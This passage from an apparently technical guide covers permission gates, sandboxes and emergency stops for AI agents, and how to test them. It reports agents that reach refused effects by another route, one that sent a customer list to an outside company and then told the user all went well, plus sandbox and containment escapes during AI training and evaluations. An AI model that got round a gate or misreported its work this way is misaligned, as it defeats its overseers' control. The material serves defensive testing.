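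*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by agents. As they approved more of it, they wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of the drop could be justified trust in an agent that had done well. But reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining attention better.

A gate shouldn't learn its rules from past approvals. Fokou considers a system that would learn which actions a user always approves, but warns that an attacker could train it with a series of harmless requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that approvals may be unreliable even without an attacker, because someone who keeps clicking "allow" may just be tired or in a hurry.

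Even a fresh approver can be persuaded, which is a separate weakness. If the agent writes the explanation that the manager reads, a misled agent will write a misleading case for the refund. Jing concedes that people can be persuaded but did not measure how often this happens. Fokou's tests don't measure it either, because a program simulated the human answers.

The shop can reduce both problems by having the gate write the request from fields it has checked. A manager would then read "Refund 140 dollars to the card used for this order; the limit without approval is 100". The agent's comments would appear separately, marked as unverified. For commands, the prompt should show the command line and describe its effect.

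Asking managers for consent less often also helps. *POLAR* (2026) checks in advance whether the system could completely reverse an action, and can ask only when it could not. This is a reasonable way to limit demands on a manager's attention, but it doesn't identify harmful actions. In tests on customer-service tasks, the actions it blocked most often included ordinary requests such as changing a flight and cancelling an order.

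### Emergency overrides

Sometimes a person needs to permit something the rules forbid. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a gate that allows for this without giving the model any say. Every call has an impact level, usually 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The gate requires

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c),

where I(t, p) is the impact of tool t with arguments p, σ is the level granted to the current task, and c is a cap on that tool. A routine scheduled task has σ = 0, a task started by a human operator has σ = 1, and an explicit override has σ = 2. A deletion is therefore refused during ordinary work, and goes ahead under an override only if the tool's cap also permits it. An outside service can still refuse access to the particular file or account, and if that service doesn't respond, the gate refuses the call.

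An override should cover one action or a few minutes, record who used it, and expire automatically. In rare cases, it is even simpler for the shop's manager to log in to the payment provider's website and make the refund by hand, which leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

An emergency stop for the agent must work even when the gate does not. *AuthGuard-R* refuses ordinary actions after any fault but authorizes a small set of emergency actions in advance. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or call for help, each under narrow conditions. Refusing every action could itself cause an injury if the robot is holding something heavy. The shop's equivalent might be a fixed message to the manager and a switch that makes the executor reject everything.

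KAIJU also lets an operator interrupt a running task with a message. New steps wait, and those already running finish. A model then reads the message and decides whether to continue, stop or change the plan. This is useful for redirecting an agent, but it can't serve as an emergency stop because the model can decide to continue.

### What to tell a refused agent

After a refusal, an agent usually tries something else, and its next attempt depends partly on what it has been told. Researchers disagree about how much to tell it.

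In KAIJU, a model plans the tool calls and a separate layer runs them. If the gate blocks a call, the model gets only a report that the step failed, as it would if the tool had broken. Guerin and Guerin argue that an attacker who knows why a call failed can keep adjusting it until it gets through. Their experiments measured speed and completed tasks, so they don't show how much protection withholding the reason adds.

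Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model ScopeGate's reason for each refusal over 40 rounds. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Another nine attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. The test used only one attacker with a small budget, and even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 29 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 10%. There is still good reason to expect this result, because learning that an account is not on the approved list doesn't help an attacker add it.

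Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that a refusal can itself leak information, a problem that neither approach settles. Suppose an agent tries to read a protected file and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The error reveals that the file exists, and the agent can pass this on to an outsider without having read the contents. A gate that tracks only data from successful calls will not detect the leak.

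Chinaei's gate, the Agentic Reference Monitor, records each refusal and links it to the agent's next tool call. If that call is an email to an outsider, the gate blocks it as possibly influenced by the refusal. The rule is crude because nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model. It misses an agent that waits a few steps before sending the message, and it blocks calls that the refusal did not influence. Applied literally, the published procedure would never let an agent recover, because each blocked call is a new refusal that is linked to the next call. Chinaei tested three constructed attacks and did not measure how often the gate wrongly blocks a call. An operator who adopts this rule should limit it to calls that send information out, and let a person remove the link.

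The main argument for giving reasons with a refusal is that the reasoning component may have made an honest mistake. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and explained how to satisfy it, for example by asking the customer to confirm.

| Result across five Qwen models | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
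| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The agents wasted fewer calls and corrected more of their mistakes, though most refused actions stayed refused and the gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. The gate might also find the correction itself. In a later replay of the refusals, a search program found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value. Most of these corrections sent the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received them, so their effect is unknown.

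A hint can also do harm, depending on what it suggests. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied the advice, such as the name of another tool, that developers put in error messages to help agents recover from faults. When this advice accompanied a refusal, seven of nine models produced the forbidden effect by another route in 46% to 100% of runs, up from 3% to 30% without it. No attacker was involved. In a test with real software, an agent put a customer list where an outside company would collect it, then told the user that all had gone well.

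The same study gives a reason to doubt KAIJU's generic message. When a failure came with no explanation, the models treated it much like a technical fault and looked for another way to do the task more often than after a stated refusal. In KAIJU, a model plans a replacement for each failed step, possibly with a different tool. The gate checks the replacement too, but if the rules have a gap, the model may be more likely to find it after a vague message.

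In a log, this failure appears as a refusal followed by an allowed call with the same result. Lian and colleagues removed the advice from refusals but left it in reports of genuine faults, which reduced bypasses of high-risk refusals from 63% to 18% on four models. When the gate also kept a record of refused effects and blocked other routes to them, bypasses fell to zero in their scenarios. Agents still recovered from 82% of genuine faults, compared with 83% with no defence. Such a record would also help people who refuse an agent's requests. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several, but the agent continued with another approach.

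On this evidence, the shop should tell its agent plainly that the gate refused the request and which requirement the agent can meet. A message such as "Refunds must go to the card used for the order" helps an honest agent and gives an attacker nothing useful. The shop has more reason to withhold an explanation when the verdict comes from a classifier or a model, since each explanation would show an attacker which wording came closer to passing. It also has reason to do so when the answer would reveal private facts. For example, a request for another customer's order should get the same reply whether or not that order exists. The full reason should go in a log that the operator can read but the agent cannot.

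### Undoing a wrong approval

Gates and managers will sometimes approve the wrong thing. A *snapshot* is a copy of a file or record saved before a change, and a *rollback* restores it. In OpenParallax, a component called Chronicle takes a snapshot before the system overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, and records the time, the action and the gate's verdict with it. The agent cannot alter the snapshots, and only the user can order a rollback.

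By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. An agent that overwrites 150 product photographs in one afternoon could therefore displace the earliest snapshots before anyone notices. The shop should base the limit on the size of its largest routine job. It should also check that snapshots cover files changed by scripts, because OpenParallax may not know in advance which files those are.

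Restoring an old copy can destroy newer work, such as a price that an employee corrected after the agent damaged the page. The person restoring it should first compare the old copy with the current version. A database is harder to restore than a page because later orders may depend on an incorrect entry.

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo some effects. Fokou gives sent emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services as examples, and recommends human approval for such actions. Payments are another example. If a secret key leaks, the shop can replace it but cannot undo what someone did with it in the meantime. A leaked home address is worse because the shop cannot give the customer a new one.

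## Testing the gate and reading the results

An operator can measure a gate's error rate by sending it actions whose correct verdict is known. The test has to count false denials as well as *misses*, which are approvals of actions the gate should have refused.

### Feeding actions straight to the gate

A test that sends the whole agent hostile emails and counts the bad refunds can overstate how well the gate works, because the model ignores many attacks by itself. Suppose the shop sends 200 hostile emails, the model proposes a bad refund in response to six, and the gate misses three of those. The system has stopped 98.5% of the attacks, but the gate has stopped only half of the bad refunds it checked. If the shop later switches to a cheaper model that proposes bad refunds in response to 120 of the emails, the same gate lets 60 through.

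A model may refuse a dangerous request itself, which leaves the gate untested on that request. Testers avoid this by replacing the model with a program that sends the gate the requests a compromised model might make. Fokou left the models out of the main tests for this reason and calls the method *Assume-Compromise Evaluation*. Jing met the same problem when sending 94 dangerous commands through an agent to test a sandbox. The agent refused five, and Jing excluded those from the sandbox's results.

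Test requests should arrive through the same interface and in the same format as the agent's requests. A test that calls the gate's decision function directly skips the code that parses requests, and that code in Jing's Linux gate once lost a command's arguments.

### Fokou's test of OpenParallax

Fokou submitted 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions to OpenParallax. The harmful ones included plain deletions, chains of tool calls, commands disguised by encoding, and 26 attacks on the gate itself. The legitimate ones were everyday development work, such as installing packages, building a project and sending email.

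| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

At the strictest setting, OpenParallax's classifier also checks the seven types of action that it skips by default. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false denials by labelling ordinary files, emails and web requests as attacks with full confidence.

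The better setting depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions a year and one in 1,000 is harmful. The default setting would let through about one of the 100 harmful actions. The strictest setting would stop that one but refuse about 36,000 legitimate actions. Fokou's 50 actions are not a sample of any particular operator's work, so the real numbers would differ, but few operators could accept anything close to that trade-off. They can turn the classifier on only for the types of action where missing a harmful action would do lasting damage.

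The other four false denials came from the separate language model that judges doubtful requests. All four requests were commands, which OpenParallax handles the same way at both settings, and Fokou attributes the denials to variation in the model's answers between runs. The default setting might therefore have refused four legitimate actions in another run, instead of none. The same variation may explain one of the three misses at the default setting, a command that prints environment variables. An operator whose gate includes a model should run each case several times and report how much the results vary.

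The first version of Fokou's rules did not protect credential files, the system's list of user accounts or OpenParallax's own folder. Fokou added rules for these, along with 17 patterns for suspicious shell commands, and then obtained the results above. Because the test cases helped to shape the final rules, new attacks may succeed more often than those in the test. An operator who wants a fairer estimate can set aside 80 of the 280 cases before writing any rules and run those 80 only once, at the end.

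Fokou's figures also measure the gate's verdicts much more than the strength of the barrier around it. All 26 attacks on the gate failed, but each was a request that the gate could examine and refuse. The test program bypassed the agent process, so no case tried to reach the gate's memory or files from inside that process. OpenParallax's startup probes check a few such routes to the gate, and the operator has to test the rest separately.

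### How much each layer stops

Jing added protection in stages and ran the same attacks at each stage. Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 122 disguise a dangerous operation, for example by using an abbreviated file name or by deleting a file through Python. Five of the 122 could not run because Windows PowerShell does not recognise the disguised commands. Jing excluded these so that no gate would get credit for stopping them, which left 117.

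| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 of 117 | 98.3% | 94.0% to 99.5% |
| String gate, which checks the command's text | 51 of 117 | 43.6% | 35.0% to 52.6% |
| Full gate, with typed requests and approval credentials | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 23.1% to 39.6% |
| Full gate and operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% | 4.1% to 14.0% |

Each stage stopped some attacks that had succeeded at the stage before (64, then 15, then 27) and let through none that had failed. Jing added several features at once to make the full gate, so it is hard to say which one stopped the 15. The last stage added only the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the full gate had let through. Many of these reached a forbidden file by an unusual name or through another program. Such tricks can get past a check of the request, but the operating system has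 to find the real file before changing it.

An operator who copies Jing's gate without the sandbox should therefore expect a result closer to 30.8% than to 7.7%. Jing raises the same criticism of the paper's own design, since readers could otherwise attribute the sandbox's effect on the overall figure to the gate.

As in Jing's tests of models, an attack "succeeded" here if the system either permitted it or asked for approval.

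### Testing the sandbox on a real machine

Jing obtained the 7.7% with a simulation of the sandbox, then checked it by running 94 of the commands against the real one. Only 66 of those runs tested the sandbox, because the others had no effect, could not run or gave no clear result. In the 66, the system refused 61 commands and five (7.6%) had an effect.

The simulation predicted that five of the 94 commands would have an effect. Five did, but none of them were the five it had predicted. It was right about the other 84 (89.4%), which it correctly predicted would have no effect. Because matching totals can hide wrong predictions, an operator comparing a simulation with reality should also check individual cases.

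Jing next ran the commands with the sandbox switched off. Six of them could have reached the live system, so Jing excluded those in advance and compared the other 88 with and without the sandbox. In 45 pairs, the system refused the command with the sandbox on and executed it with the sandbox off. The opposite never happened. If the sandbox made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be

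2 × 0.5^45 ≈ 5.7 × 10^−14.

The sandbox therefore changed the outcome in 45 of 88 pairs (51.1%). The switch that turned off the sandbox also turned off a rule that refuses unanswered approval requests, so that rule may account for a few of the 45.

Of the five commands that had an effect with the sandbox on, three deleted files in the folder where the agent was allowed to work. The agent's own temporary files made the fourth result unreliable. The fifth deleted a decoy file outside that folder, on a different drive, and reported success. The sandbox blocked writes outside the folder on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that contained the folder. Jing's simulation was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks a write also blocks a deletion.

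One deletion in 66 cases is only 1.5%, but an agent that discovers the gap can use it repeatedly. If the gate's rules were on the second drive, the agent could delete them. An operator should test creating, changing and deleting files separately on every drive, and also use ordinary file permissions to protect the gate's files.

In the simulation, 11 of 54 legitimate tasks (20.4%) were initially counted as false denials. Jing reviewed them and found that five only read data, which the real sandbox permits, so the rate fell to 11.1%. The gate had approved the other six, but the sandbox refused them, mainly because the gate's list of writable places included a temporary area that the sandbox's list did not. An operator can recognize this fault in the log as an approval followed by a refusal to execute, and can fix it by making the two lists match.

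### Planting defects in the gate

A perfect score can mean that the gate is good or that the test is easy. In each of two rounds, Jing's Linux gate gave the right verdict on all 61 cases in a fixed set. To find out which defects such tests would detect, Jing used *mutation testing*, making a small deliberate change to the gate and rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that defect.

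Suppose someone changes the shop's refund limit from 100 dollars to 1,000. A test with refunds of 50 and 5,000 dollars would still pass, because the altered gate allows the first and refuses the second, as before. The shop would learn that it also needs to test a refund of 101 dollars.

Jing planted 50 changes, and the tests detected 46 (92%). They did not notice when the altered gate did any of the following:

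- It left `su`, a command for switching accounts, off its list of privileged programs.
- It applied the rule for a general folder when a more specific folder inside it had its own rule.
- It used the text of a declared path without following links to the real location.
- It ignored a warning sign that appears when a pattern such as `*.txt` matches several files.

Adding a test case for each of the first three would close the gap. Detecting the fourth depends on which files are in the test folder, and deleting one decoy file raised the score to 47 of 50. Testers should therefore restore the same files before every run and record which files they used.

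An earlier round of testing compared only verdicts, so it missed six changes that altered the gate's stated reason but not its verdict. Comparing the reasons as well caught five of the six. A wrong reason matters because a gate that refuses an action for the wrong reason may allow it after an unrelated rule changes.

Jing wrote the rules, the test cases and the planted changes, and acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot. An operator can reduce this risk by having someone who did not write the rules write some of the tests. The gate did worse on 216 older commands that Jing translated from the Windows benchmark to Linux. It allowed 30 that it should have refused according to the original benchmark. In 20 of these, the translation had lost or changed the attack. The gate allowed the other ten because it protects certain folders only by location, while the Windows system protected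 them by name.

### Watching what happens on the machine

A correct verdict only helps if the executor obeys it, so Jing ran 65 scripts on Linux, 57 forbidden and eight harmless, and compared the machine's files before and after. Jing first blocked scripts only when the gate returned "deny", then also when it returned "ask". For comparison, Jing wrote the gate's policy as a profile for AppArmor, a standard Linux tool that restricts which files a program can use.

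| Set-up | Forbidden scripts that had an effect | Harmless scripts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 25 of 57 | 0 of 8 |
| Gate, blocking on "deny" | 0 of 57 | 0 of 8 |
| Gate, blocking on "deny" or "ask" | 0 of 57 | 8 of 8 |
| AppArmor profile | 8 of 57 | 0 of 8 |

The number of escapes fell from 25 to zero once the executor followed the gate's decisions. AppArmor still allowed eight, partly because a list of permitted folders cannot stop a program from destroying the contents of a folder it is allowed to use.

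Blocking scripts whenever the gate returned "ask" stopped every harmless script, because the gate returned "ask" for comment lines and other standard text around the commands. Jing fixed this in the program that calls the gate by removing that text before the check. The stricter setting then blocked all 57 forbidden scripts and none of the harmless ones.

The experiment also shows that the programs being tested can damage the results. Jing kept the results file in a folder that the scripts could write to. During a run without the gate, one script emptied the file, destroying 47 results, and another added a forged one. The test program started a new file and carried on. Jing's comparison of files did not cover that folder, so it recorded the damage as no effect. Test results should be stored on a machine that the tested programs cannot reach.

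On another occasion, a run without the gate deleted some decoys, and the next run began on the damaged system. That run reported an escape, and the gate's score on the fixed set fell from 61 to 59. Both problems disappeared when Jing restored the original system. Three errors in the Windows tests also produced believable numbers at first: some commands never reached the agent, a staged script never ran, and the test program counted words in ordinary prose as refusals.

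Testers can catch many such errors with two controls. The first checks that a harmless action runs and takes effect, which shows that requests are arriving. The second checks that a forbidden action takes effect when the gate is off, which shows that the test can detect an escape.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose that a gate misses a fraction p of attacks, and that a tester draws n attacks independently and at random from those the gate will face. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

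(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 280 attacks without a miss, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/280), or about 1.1%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss to show that a gate misses fewer than one attack in 1,000. The same formula works for false denials.

| Result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Fokou, strictest setting: no misses in 280 | 1.1% |
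| Mellafe Zuvic, attacking model: no misses in 29 | 9.8% |
| Fokou, default setting: no false denials in 50 | 5.8% |
| Mellafe Zuvic: no false denials in 10 | 26% |
| Jing, Linux scripts: no false denials in 8 | 31% |

At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

These calculations assume random attacks, but attackers choose their requests deliberately. A tester could have sent ScopeGate's prototype a million ordinary amounts above its ceiling without finding the "not a number" bug. A gate made of fixed rules returns the same result whenever the request and the recorded facts are the same. Its miss rate therefore depends on which requests it receives, and someone who finds a gap can raise that rate from almost zero to 100% by sending only requests that exploit it.

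An attacker's attempts are not independent either. The attacker can learn from each refusal and, after one success, can repeat the same request. Sending one request to a fixed rule 100 times gives no more information than sending it once. Prepared test cases can also affect each other. Jing's 65 scripts shared one machine, so blocking one script could change the files that a later script found. Jing therefore compares whole runs instead of treating each script as a separate observation.

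The 1.1% is therefore not a limit on what an attacker can achieve. The formula is more useful for false denials, because an operator can draw a random sample from the agent's real work. If the gate allows all 300 legitimate requests in such a sample, the operator can be fairly confident that it refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate requests.

An operator testing a gate against attacks learns more from a capable opponent that keeps trying than from a longer list of prepared cases. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects its systems from models in development. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test this containment by trying to reach the internet or break through its boundaries. OpenAI's October post, *Securing our frontier model training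 environment*, says its testing agents found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, among other things. These tests concern the barrier around a model, not a gate's verdicts on single actions. A small operator cannot match this effort, but it can let a model attack a copy of its gate overnight.

### A test plan

The tests should run on a replica of the system, with a dummy payment service, invented customers and no working credentials. When Jing first tried to run commands without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. A check after each case revealed the deletion, and Jing restored the file. The replica also needs an isolated network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents with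 internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

| What to test | What to do on the replica | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | With the gate off, use the agent's account to try every route in the inventory | No effect occurs |
| Write attempts | From the agent's account, try to create, change and delete the gate's files on every drive, and change any data that a nightly job copies into them | The gate's files and rules are the same the next day |
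| Forbidden requests | Send values just outside each limit, wrong accounts and disguised file names | The gate refuses each for the expected reason |
| Altered approvals | Change the file, amount or destination after approval, reuse an approval, and give one approval to two executors at once | The dummy service records no altered payment and no second payment |
| Faults | Stop the gate, fill the log, disconnect the order records and damage the rules file | Nothing runs during the fault, and the same legitimate request succeeds after the repair |
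| Legitimate work | Replay a random sample of last month's requests, with customers' details replaced | The gate allows each request and the executor completes it |

Testers should judge each result by the files and the dummy service's records, because the gate's log shows only what the gate decided.

The inventory should include services that seem too minor to matter. In September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organizations to test their emergency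 shutdown and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. The shop should time its own shutdown, starting from the alarm.

Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI built new tests from those failures. It also replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with new safeguards in place, and reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The shop can likewise turn every wrong approval and every false denial into a permanent test case.

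The shop should repeat the whole plan after every change to the gate, its rules, the executor, the agent's tools or the operating system. When the model changes, the shop should rerun the legitimate work, because the new model may phrase requests in ways the gate does not recognize. Each run should also include a few planted defects, such as a refund limit of 1,000 dollars, to confirm that the tests still detect them. If a verdict changes from one run to the next, someone should explain why before the new version goes live, even if the new verdict is a refusal.
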